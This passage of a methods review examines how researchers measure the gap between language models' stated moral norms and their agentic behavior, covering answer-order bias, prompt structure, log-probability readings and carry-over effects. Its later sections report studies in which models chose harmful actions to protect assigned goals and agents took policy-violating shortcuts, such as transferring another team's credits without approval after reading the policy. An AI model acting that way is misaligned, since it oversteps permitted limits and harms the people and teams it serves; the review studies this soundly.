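Oh and Demberg found a very similar problem when they checked a 2024 study by Takemoto, which used the self-driving-car dilemmas to compare the moral preferences of several models with those of people. Takemoto's program presented the option that spared the elderly as "Case 1" 6,385 times and as "Case 2" only 2,071 times, so a model that always chose "Case 1" would have spared the elderly about three times out of four. The data had similar imbalances for sex, fitness, social status and several other attributes.

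With Takemoto's data and labels, Llama 2 7B leaned slightly towards "Case 1" and appeared to prefer saving the elderly, males and the physically fit. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas and showed almost no preference on most attributes. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 still had fairly consistent preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed from those Takemoto reported.

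In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found the same effect on a larger scale when they put questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. For example, models tended to choose the option labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the model's size. All 43 models are now several generations old.

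### How many answers depend on the order?

Counterbalancing corrects the average, but researchers running a gap study that matches each answer to an action need to know which individual answers depend on the order. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions in both orders at temperature zero. The first model changes its answer on 20 questions, picking A both times on 16 and B both times on 4. The second changes its answer on 60, picking A both times on 36 and B both times on 24. Both models pick A 56% of the time overall, but the order decides three times as many answers in the second model as in the first.

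Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that this holds generally. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

$$\operatorname{SD}(f)=FL\times\operatorname{SD}(g)$$

where $f$ is the share of all answers that each letter receives, $FL$ is the flip rate across orders, and $g$ is the share each letter receives among the questions whose answers flip. SD is the standard deviation across letters. In the example, both models have an $\operatorname{SD}(f)$ of 0.06, as $0.2\times0.3$ in one case and $0.6\times0.1$ in the other. A question with a stable answer contributes nothing to the unevenness, because its answer visits every letter equally often.

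Ok and colleagues then measured both factors in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, as the odds calculation above predicts. They also compared two remedies. Dividing out an estimate of the model's letter preference made the flipped answers less lopsided but removed almost no flips. Combining the probabilities from an order and its reverse stopped the flips on about a third of the affected questions, in some cases by settling on the same wrong answer. Norm questions have no answer key, so a researcher using this remedy could not tell whether a stable answer reflected the model's own view or a remaining bias.

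Answer order affects larger and newer models less, at least for factual questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst position was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. At least that share of answers must have changed with the order. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With the same prompt in Chinese, the gap for GPT-5.2 was 20.8 points.

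Li and colleagues describe models in thinking mode as nearly immune to position bias. This may not hold for questions about norms. Reasoning about a factual question can show that one answer is clearly best, but two options in a moral dilemma may remain close however long the model reasons.

### Order on opinion scales

The World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, is closer to norm questions because it includes questions about whether various kinds of conduct are justifiable. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 of its questions to language models in the original form and eleven altered forms, 25 times each. The July 2025 version of the paper covers nine models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All nine were more likely to choose an answer when it came last than when it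 came first.

Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias, like that of people who favour the last item when a list is read aloud. However, they renumbered the options when they reversed them, so "5" was always last. A bias towards high numbers would have produced the same result.

Reversing the options changed the answers more than removing the "don't know" option did, and almost every model's answers changed most when the options were reversed and the question was also paraphrased. The two largest models often reproduced their original distribution of answers exactly on more than half of the questions, compared with fewer than 5% for Llama 3.2 1B. Exact reproduction is a very strict test, because a model that gives one of two answers 90% of the time will produce the same counts in two sets of 25 replies to the identical prompt only about one time in five. Random variation between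 samples therefore explains some of the small model's poor score.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer as members of demographic groups. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again towards the later options. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, that would be 1.2 points, enough to move an action from "neither" to "somewhat wrong". The study then used the reversed order for half of all samples. By contrast, the main measure in *Stance Drift* (2026) was 0.570 when the options ran from agreement to disagreement and 0.584 when they were reversed. But individual changes may cancel out in a summary figure like this, as with Luna's repeated answers.

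### Changing the structure of the prompt

Removing the answer options is a bigger change than reordering them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose edits to Reddit dilemmas the previous section described, also varied the structure of the prompt. Their usual prompt asked for one of five verdicts and then an explanation. They compared it with a prompt that asked for the explanation first, one that put the instructions in the system message, and one that contained only the dilemma, so the model could reply in any form.

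The sample had 1,200 original and edited posts, split equally among four kinds of verdict based on GPT-4.1's first answer under the usual prompt. The 100 unedited posts show the effect of structure alone.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
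| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

With 100 posts per model, each figure is uncertain by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points either way. Even so, instructions in the system message had a clearly larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on Claude.

Asking for the explanation first might matter because the model then chooses its verdict in light of what it has written. The effect of the system message is harder to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that they moved identical instructions into the system message, but the prompts they print differ. For example, the system message leaves out the sentence stating that nobody needs to be held accountable, which is part of the usual prompt's definition of the nobody-at-fault verdict. Some of the 22.5% may therefore come from rewording.

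Models that reason at length before answering were not much more stable. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the three structured prompts on the full sample. The most informative comparisons are between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave matching verdicts under two structured prompts 78.8% of the time with extended thinking and 77.6% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning version, R1, did so 73.0% of the time, and V3 did so 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini gave matching verdicts much more often than GPT-4.1 (85.1% against 71.1%), but the two differ in more than reasoning.

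The reasoning models' verdicts matched across the three prompts 37.9% of the time when the models rechecked their conclusions under all three, compared with 76.2% when they rechecked under none. The most likely explanation is that hard dilemmas cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

### Does structure matter more than the story?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the structure of the prompt matters more than anything else they varied, but the flip rates they compare come from different mixes of posts. They measured the effect of editing the story on the full collection, where the stable verdicts that blame only the other party make up 55.6%, compared with a quarter in the balanced sample.

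This distortion can be estimated. Across all four prompts, 40.5% of the verdicts that blamed only the other party changed at least once, compared with about 80% for each of the other three kinds. The average is 71% with equal numbers of each kind and would be about 58% in the natural mix. If the same ratio applies to each prompt separately, the flip rates would drop to about 19% for either structured change and 45% for free text. Edits to the story affected the four kinds of verdict even more unequally, and if the structured changes did too, their rates would be between 12% and 18%.

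On these estimates, free text still flips far more verdicts than any other change, but the two structured prompts don't. Retelling the story from another viewpoint, which also changed the question and labels, flipped 24.3% of verdicts in the natural mix. Each structured prompt flipped a smaller share than that, even in a sample full of fragile verdicts. The claim that structure matters most therefore depends on the free-text result.

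Repeating the same prompt would flip roughly 3–6% of verdicts in the natural mix, and probably more in the balanced sample. Claude's flip rates of 11% and 13% in the balanced sample may therefore not be far above the rate from repetition alone.

### The cost of scoring free text

Someone has to turn a free-text reply into a verdict before anyone can count flips, and the scoring adds errors of its own. With two possible verdicts, suppose a share $f$ of verdicts really changes when the options disappear, and the scorer misreads a share $e$ of the replies regardless of whether the verdict changed. The measured flip rate is then

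$$f(1-e)+(1-f)e=f+e-2ef$$

If no answers really change, the measured rate is $e$. With $f=0.20$ and $e=0.08$, the measured rate is about 25%. In a gap study, the same misreadings would make a model that always does what it says is right appear to act against some of its answers.

A language model scored the replies in the Reddit study, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva name GPT-4.1-mini in their method description and accuracy check, but Gemini in two tables. GPT-4.1-mini is better supported, since they checked it against people and used Gemini 2.5 Flash for other annotation in the same project. If Gemini did score the replies, the accuracy check doesn't apply to the published figures.

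In the check, two people who sorted a sample of replies into the five verdicts agreed on 66.1% of them (kappa 0.57). When they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7% (kappa 0.76). So the replies are often unclear about how the blame is divided, even to a careful human reader. GPT-4.1-mini did worse on the five verdicts, matching the two readers on 47.5% and 55.9% of the 59 replies in the final comparison. It did well on the simpler question, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90.

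If the scorer erred that often across all replies, about half of the verdicts would appear to flip even if none had changed, which is close to the measured 55%. The true error rate is probably lower, because the check deliberately included many ambiguous replies. Still, the 55% is not a reliable estimate of the share of verdicts that free text changes.

The shift in who gets the blame is better established. Under the usual prompt, 38.2% of verdicts blamed only the narrator, compared with 9.2% in free text. The share of replies scored as containing no verdict also rose to 21% in free text. GPT-4.1-mini put 40% of the checked replies in that category, while human readers put 15–19% there. If it overused the category by the same factor throughout, the true share would be 8–10%. Even if the remaining 11–13 points were all replies that blamed only the narrator, the share blaming only the narrator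 would rise to about 22%, still well below 38.2%.

Part of this drop may come from how Van Nuenen and Sachdeva built the sample. They picked posts by the verdict GPT-4.1 gave in a single run under the usual prompt. Some of the posts on which it blamed the narrator were borderline, and a new run under any other prompt would clear the narrator in some of them. This would also help explain why flips under the new prompts cleared a narrator 4.3 times as often as they blamed one. But it is unlikely to explain most of the drop from 38% to 9%. When nobody asks for a verdict, the models seem to offer sympathy and practical advice, and often don't say who was wrong.

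### When the options forbid "it depends"

A free-text reply to the backup question might be "Not normally, but it's fine if a newer copy exists." If the only options are "yes" and "no", the model can't include this exception and will probably pick "no", based on the situation it treats as typical. If the agent later finds a newer copy and deletes the old one, the study will show a gap between the stated norm and the agent's behavior, even though the free-text reply allowed the deletion.

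"It depends" can also mean that the considerations are evenly balanced. A forced choice then still produces an answer, but an option's letter or position may determine it, as in the example of the model with no view. Counterbalancing helps tell the two meanings apart, because a conditional "no" should stay the same when the order changes, while a "no" given when the considerations are balanced will often change.

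Some models refuse to choose even when the question format requires an answer. In Oh and Demberg's replication, Llama 2 7B gave no valid choice in about 20% of cases, typically writing that it could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they excluded it because it can't be used to calculate preferences. Rupprecht and colleagues told their models that they must pick an option, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave no usable answer to questions about elections 91.3% of the time.

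Leaving such replies out can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 80% of replies are valid and 60% of those are "no". If the model had given a valid answer every time, the share of "no" could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%, so reporting that range is more honest than reporting 60%.

Adding an option for uncertainty may not be enough. The structured prompts in the Reddit study included one for posts that leave out a detail needed to reach a verdict, but the models chose it in only 0.2% of answers when the explanation came first and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message. These figures are not directly comparable with the 21% in free text, where the category covered any reply that gave advice without judging anyone. A reply that only gives advice may leave out a clear verdict that the model would give if asked, whereas a request for more facts may mean that the model's norm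 depends on them. For the backup, the researcher could check which applies by asking again with the facts of the episode filled in, including whether a newer copy exists.

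## What do log-probabilities show that a written answer does not?

When a model writes "no" to the backup question, the probability of that answer may have been 0.51 or 0.99, and a single reply doesn't show which. Some services also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, so a researcher can see a near-tie directly. She would need about 10,000 replies to tell 0.51 from 0.49 by sampling, with a standard error of 0.005.

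### Three readings

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compare three ways of turning a model's output into a distribution over the answer options. The token reading takes the model's scores $z_k$ for the option letters at the point where the answer should start, and ignores every other token:

$$p^{\text{token}}_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{options}}e^{z_j}}$$

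The sequence reading scores each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". It uses perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is low for text that the model finds likely:

$$\text{ppl}_k=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}\qquad p^{\text{seq}}_k=\frac{1/\text{ppl}_k}{\sum_j 1/\text{ppl}_j}$$

The text reading counts how many of $N$ sampled replies chose each option:

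$$p^{\text{text}}_k=\frac{n_k}{N}$$

Sampling can miss uncommon answers. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five replies at a temperature of 0.7, which lowers the option's probability to about 4%. Reading answers from text also requires a rule for replies that choose nothing. Shen and colleagues split each such reply equally among the options, so a model that always refused would look evenly divided.

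### When the model would write neither letter

The token reading rescales the probabilities of the letters so that they add up to 1. Suppose the options for the backup question are "A. No" and "B. Yes". The model gives "A" a probability of 0.03 and "B" a probability of 0.01, and the other 0.96 goes to words that open a refusal or an explanation. The token reading is then

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.01}=75\%$$

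for "no", although 96 replies in 100 would start with neither letter. Some of those replies might still reach a verdict further on. Depending on what they say, the share of all replies that end in "no" could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) asked six open models to answer a moral questionnaire with a digit from 1 to 6. One of them, NorMistral, wrote Norwegian prose instead. To work around this, the study kept only the probabilities of the six digits and rescaled them. This gives every model a score but doesn't show what answer NorMistral would have reached in its prose.

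Many services return only the most probable tokens, so an option letter may be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20 tokens and divides the leftover probability among any missing options, up to a cap. If the list has no usable option, the paper records a uniform distribution, so a model that was about to refuse would be recorded as equally likely to choose each option.

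A researcher can detect all of this by reporting the total probability of the option labels before rescaling. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two moral violations was worse. Together, the two labels received an average of 98.4% of the probability for Llama 4 and 99.99% for GPT-5.2, so rescaling changed almost nothing.

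A researcher reading log-probabilities also has to look up the right token. Most models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, and Shen and colleagues found that some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the version with the space. In some cases, switching between the two versions changed the answer to more than half of the questions.

### Does the first token match the written reply?

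In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare log-probabilities directly with written answers in models trained to follow instructions. They gave six models 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, showing each question with its options in ten different orders, and used a trained classifier to match the written replies to the options. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable token, so a reply that starts with an option letter almost has to agree with the answer read from the log-probabilities. Disagreement arises mainly when the reply starts with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal.

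The answer read from token probabilities differed from the written answer on 66.2% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much of this, as the 7B model refused about half of the questions, but a considerable share of the mismatches had other causes. On a set of moral scenarios from MMLU, the 7B model refused every question, while a token reading would have assigned it a moral judgement each time.

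The prompt could also distort the token reading more than the written answer. When Wang and colleagues added a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C", the token reading for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. They also varied less across option orders in five of the six models, although refusals may account for some of that stability, because a model that refuses in every order counts as consistent.

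Newer models follow format instructions better, which removes one cause of the mismatch. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) had models choose the moral of a fable and found that scoring the most probable letter instead of the generated letter changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But they tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on only 100 fables and looked at the first generated token in both cases, so the result can't show whether a longer reply would have reached the same answer.

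*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) compares label probabilities with longer replies. In 94 fictional scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to choose between taking a harmful action and losing a goal it had been assigned. Jaipersaud and Creager kept the scenarios fixed and changed the form of the response.

| Form of response | Harmful, all responses | Harmful, among responses that took either course |
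|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence of free text | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 84.9% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because the two labels did not allow a third option, such as escalating the problem. In that column, the model chose harm more than twice as often by tool call as by label. The model was not asked what was right in any of the three formats. A researcher who treated the label probabilities as its norm and the tool calls as its behavior would therefore report a large gap that came from the response format.

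In a separate experiment, the model called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after the label for the harmful option and 3% of the time after the label for refusal. But the label was still in the context when the model acted, and Jaipersaud and Creager had often inserted it themselves. The model therefore acts in line with a label already in its transcript, even one it would rarely have picked, but the experiment doesn't show that a label read in one call would predict an action in another.

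### Which reading is most stable?

Shen and colleagues compare the three readings most directly. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For the text reading, they sampled ten replies per question at temperature 1. They asked each question in three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the same instruction with the reply already begun ("Certainly! I would select option"), and one preceded by a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the letters attached to the options and replaced the letters with digits.

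Stability was measured by how often the top answer changed and how far the whole probability distribution moved. The second measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, registers a drop in the top answer's probability from 90% to 60%, even though the top answer stays the same.

The sequence reading was the most stable on average across prompt styles and changes to the options. Neither the text reading nor the token reading was consistently more stable than the other across prompt styles, but in the Llama and Qwen families the text reading was more stable when the options changed. Larger models were more stable under every reading. Models whose top answers changed often with the prompt also tended to change them often with the options (correlations of 0.65 to 0.93).

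Part of the sequence reading's advantage may come from its formula. Suppose two options are each four tokens long, their letters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining words are nearly certain given the letter. The geometric mean takes the fourth root of each option's probability, so after the results are rescaled to sum to 100%, a token reading of 90% becomes a sequence reading of 63%. If a new prompt lowers the token reading from 90% to 60%, the same change in the model's output lowers the sequence reading only from 63% to 53%.

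This compression shrinks the distances between distributions but does not change the top answer. The published results fit this pattern. Across prompt styles, the sequence reading had smaller distances for every model, but Shen and colleagues report fewer changed answers only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral, all 7-billion-parameter models. The sequence reading's stability is therefore less impressive than it looks, since, as they point out, a reading that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless.

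To test whether each reading carried information, the researchers also named a country in the prompt. Nearly all the readings moved closer to that country's survey results. The token reading moved the most in most models, while the text reading barely moved in some models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

The more relevant test is whether the readings predict which action a model favours in a concrete situation. GPT-4-turbo wrote scenarios for each survey question, with two opposing actions, and each model rated the actions. The correlation between a model's stated values and its ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. It reached about 0.4 for the text reading in two Qwen models, but no reading was consistently the best. For some weaker models, there was no correlation or a negative one.

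These ratings are another kind of stated answer, so the study doesn't show which reading matches behavior. Some scenarios are also questionable tests of a value. In one, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the study treats proposing a nearby assisted living facility as a sign of caring less about family. Favoring the facility could be consistent with valuing family highly, so scenarios like this one may partly explain the low correlations.

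### When every probability is close to 0 or 1

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, planned to use token probabilities the way pollsters use percentages. In the pilot study, Kang gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 pairs of two-option questions in both orders and compared how often the answers to the two questions differed in each order. In people, this rate is usually about the same in either order.

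The probabilities were too extreme for the comparison to mean much. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where the study measured it. By that rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll still left 7 of 8 pairs saturated. Rescaling didn't cause the saturation, because tokens other than the two labels never received more than about two ten-millionths of the probability.

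Thirteen pairs used the letters A and B, and Kang ran each with both assignments of letters to answers. Swapping the letters changed the conclusion about whether the disagreement rates matched in 4 of the 13. In one pair, putting the first question first lowered the disagreement rate by 56 percentage points under one assignment and raised it by 92 under the other, so the average rise of 18 points doesn't describe the effect under either assignment.

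A probability near 0 or 1 doesn't measure how strongly a model endorses an answer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.999 both for deleting a backup without approval and for deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. It may still treat the second as far worse, because the probability measures how predictable the reply is, and a model can predictably answer "no" about an act it treats as only slightly wrong. If swapping the letters assigned to "yes" and "no" then turns 0.999 into 0.001, the letter decided the answer. Averaging over the two assignments, the usual counterbalancing, gives 0.5, which looks like a near-tie even though the model strongly favored one answer under each assignment.

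Kang's result comes from one small model, and the pilot couldn't establish why the probabilities were so extreme. Possible causes include training models to give committed answers and strong preferences about these particular questions. With Jaipersaud and Creager's shortest prompts, the choice probability was also close to 0 or 1 for 197 of 252 conflicts. Wasson and colleagues found more spread. Of their 60 sets of moral comparisons, 36 fitted a single ranking of the violations, and in 28 of those 36, at least one choice had a probability below 0.9.

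Even when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the log-odds (the difference between the two labels' scores) can contain some information about degree. Jaipersaud and Creager separately asked their model which goals were worse to lose and which harms were more severe. A formula based on those two scales explained 56% of the variation in the log-odds for conflicts they had not used to fit it.

Log-odds also show changes that a written answer would hide. Adding a fictional setting lowered the log-odds of the harmful choice by roughly 7 on average. According to the fitted line, a conflict with log-odds of 10 would drop to about 3.5, a fall in probability from 99.995% to 97%. Written replies would look almost the same before and after, so log-odds are also a sensitive way to detect whether an earlier episode affects a later norm answer.

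This precision applies only to the exact prompt used. Wasson and colleagues obtained each probability from a single call, but in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one.

### Closed models and models that reason first

The most immediate obstacle is that some providers return few or no log-probabilities. Marcuzzo and colleagues could get 20 per token for GPT-4o but none for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models they tested. Wasson and colleagues, who collected their data in early 2026, received five per token for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had to leave out Claude because its provider exposes none. If an answer letter is missing from a list of five, a researcher knows only that it was no more probable than the fifth token.

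Reasoning models pose a deeper problem, because the answer depends on a chain of thought $r$ that the model writes first:

$$\Pr(\text{no})=\sum_{r}\Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{no}\mid r)$$

The probabilities read after one chain of reasoning $r$ give $\Pr(\text{no}\mid r)$ for that chain alone, and this value will often be near 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already reached an answer. A researcher would have to sample many chains to find out that, say, seven in ten lead to "no". Her estimate would then be about as imprecise as one from the same number of written answers, so log-probabilities would lose their main advantage.

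Wasson and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off in every model. This gives a clean measurement, but the configuration they measured may differ from the one the models use when they act.

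## Does it matter whether the norm question comes before or after the agentic episode?

If a model answers a norm question and acts in an agentic episode in the same conversation, whichever comes first is still in its context during the second and can affect it. A change in an answer or action caused by an earlier question, answer or action in the same context is called a carry-over effect.

A well-known example in people comes from a Gallup poll of September 1997. Half of the respondents said first whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. The other half answered in the opposite order. Kang gives the share who said yes:

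| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The two men were 18 points apart when each came first and only 3 points apart when each came second.

In the poll, question order shifted both average ratings, by up to 8 points, but the two answers disagreed at almost the same rate in either order (22.1% and 22.5%). The disagreement rate is more relevant to a gap study, which counts disagreements between an answer and an action.

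The poll can't show how often people would have disagreed without carry-over, because every respondent heard both questions in one interview. The ratings given first, which the other question could not yet have influenced, are compatible with anything from 18% to 82% disagreement. With a language model, a researcher can measure this rate by asking each question in a separate call. Kang tried to compare disagreement rates across orders in a model, but nearly all the probabilities were too close to 0 or 1.

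### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured carry-over between short opinion questions in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gives 3,600 pairs.

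The models did not choose their first answers. Armstrong inserted "Yes" into one copy of the conversation and "No" into another, as if the model had written it, and then read the probabilities for the second answer. The carry-over, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is the difference between the two copies in the log-odds $\ell$ (the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no"):

$$\kappa=\ell(\text{second question}\mid\text{first answer Yes})-\ell(\text{second question}\mid\text{first answer No})$$

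Suppose the probability of answering "yes" to the second question is 0.80 after a first answer of "Yes" and 0.60 after "No". The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is their difference, 0.98. The same coupling matters much less when the second answer is nearly certain, because it would raise a probability of 0.990 only to 0.996. In the models trained to follow instructions, about two thirds of the second questions got an answer with a probability of at least 0.99 when asked alone.

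Even so, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

In 15 of the 22 models, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" less likely on more than half of the question pairs. Some of this is sensible, because someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain why the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is also the model in Kang's pilot, changed with the system prompt. An earlier "yes" made a later one more likely on 12% of pairs when the prompt asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, and on 81% when it described a helpful assistant. An agentic episode usually has yet another system prompt, so survey results may not predict even the direction of carry-over there.

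Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the point for "No" from the point for "Yes" after the same question gives a direction that records which answer came first. Averaging these directions over many questions gives one shared direction $g$ for the layer. Armstrong then removed this direction from a band of layers by replacing the part of each state $h$ that lies along it with a fixed average value $m$:

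$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-\big((h\cdot g)-m\big)\,g$$

After the removal, at most 17% of the carry-over remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of it in the instruction-trained models. Most of the carry-over therefore depends on a signal that varies little with the topic of the first question.

The signal is more than a memory of the earlier answer. Under a gentler removal that left the first token alone, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B kept only 60% and 66% of their answers to single questions with nothing before them. In these two models, the direction seems to be part of how they answer yes or no in general.

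In a gap study, an unrelated "yes" might therefore bias a later norm answer. Each of Armstrong's pairs stayed on one subject, so it remains untested whether a "yes" about chess would affect an answer about backups. The experiment also compared one inserted answer with another, so it shows how much the content of the first answer matters, but not how asking a first question differs from asking none. The setup was also quite different from an agentic episode, since the models had no tools or task and their reasoning modes were off.

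*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) is closer in subject matter. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, the prompt included a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. A view generally influenced the models more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement. But the outcome was again a rating, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier answer would also affect an action.

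### When the norm question comes first

Suppose a researcher asks whether an agent may delete a backup without approval, the model answers "no", and the researcher then gives it the full-disk task in the same conversation. The question may have reminded the model of the rule, and the model may try to act consistently with its answer. A question about a rule followed by a chance to break it also looks like a test. All three effects would make the model less likely to delete the backup, and so shrink the apparent gap between its answer and its behavior.

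If the model answers "yes", commitment could make it delete the backup more often. That would also shrink the gap, because the answer and the action would match, but the agent would be doing more of what worried the researcher. A smaller gap in this order therefore doesn't always mean better behavior.

The strongest evidence for commitment is Jaipersaud and Creager's finding, described in the previous section, that a model nearly always called the harmful tool after a label for the harmful option and almost never after a label for refusal. But those labels stood for a choice of action, and a model that has called an action wrong has not yet said whether it will take it.

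The most direct evidence on reminders comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which placed ten models in simulated workplaces with files, policies and command-line tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the policy usually prohibited. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

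A small follow-up used the two models and three tasks with the highest rates, but changed the tasks so that the official procedure could not succeed. One condition added a general reminder to report obstacles instead of using shortcuts that violate policy. The table shows how many runs included a shortcut.

| Model | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
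| Both | 13 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

The 95% intervals for the combined rates are wide (roughly 49–88% without the reminder and 9–45% with it) but don't overlap. Choosing the worst cases can exaggerate an improvement, because extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time. That is less of a concern here, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the condition without the reminder instead of reusing the original counts. Nearly all of the clear evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the difference for Gemini 3 Flash is only two runs.

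A reminder gives the agent an instruction, and this one also gave it an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished. A question such as "May an agent transfer credits without approval?" provides neither, so the model has to supply the answer itself. Two other changes reduced the shortcuts to the same 4 in 18: stating the specific prohibition in the prompt, and giving the agent a tool for reporting that it was blocked. The agent may therefore need permission to leave a task unfinished as much as it needs the rule.

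Bringing the rule to an agent's attention often doesn't stop the agent from breaking it. In a review of shortcut cases from the main experiment, the transcripts supported 83 cases. In 69 of these, the agent had opened the policy, or another document setting out the limits, before it acted. One Gemini 3 Flash agent that had received the reminder acknowledged that transfers were outside the standard workflow and then transferred 500 credits. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that had received the specific prohibition reversed a transfer to comply with it, but later decided that the other team's credits were an internal resource and transferred them again.

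Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested an intervention closer to a question. They gave agents tasks in which the rules conflicted with the goal, such as reaching Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. In one condition, the rules appeared prominently and repeatedly in the system instructions. In another, the agent had to check its own plan for violations before carrying it out. The figures below are the average share of applicable rules that agents followed under high pressure.

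| Condition | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 54.5% | 32.8% |
| Rules stated prominently and repeatedly | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| Agent checks its own plan first | 52.9% | 33.4% |

Repeating the rules seems to have helped Qwen3-32B but not GPT-4o, and checking the plan made almost no difference to either. Jiang and Tang conclude that reflection makes GPT-4o worse. Their evidence is that its adherence fell by 18.0 points under pressure with reflection and 16.6 points without it. That difference is too small to support the conclusion without a margin of error. A safer reading is that considering the rules just before acting doesn't reliably change what the agent does. A norm question asked before the episode might work differently, because the agent would answer it before it had a plan to defend.

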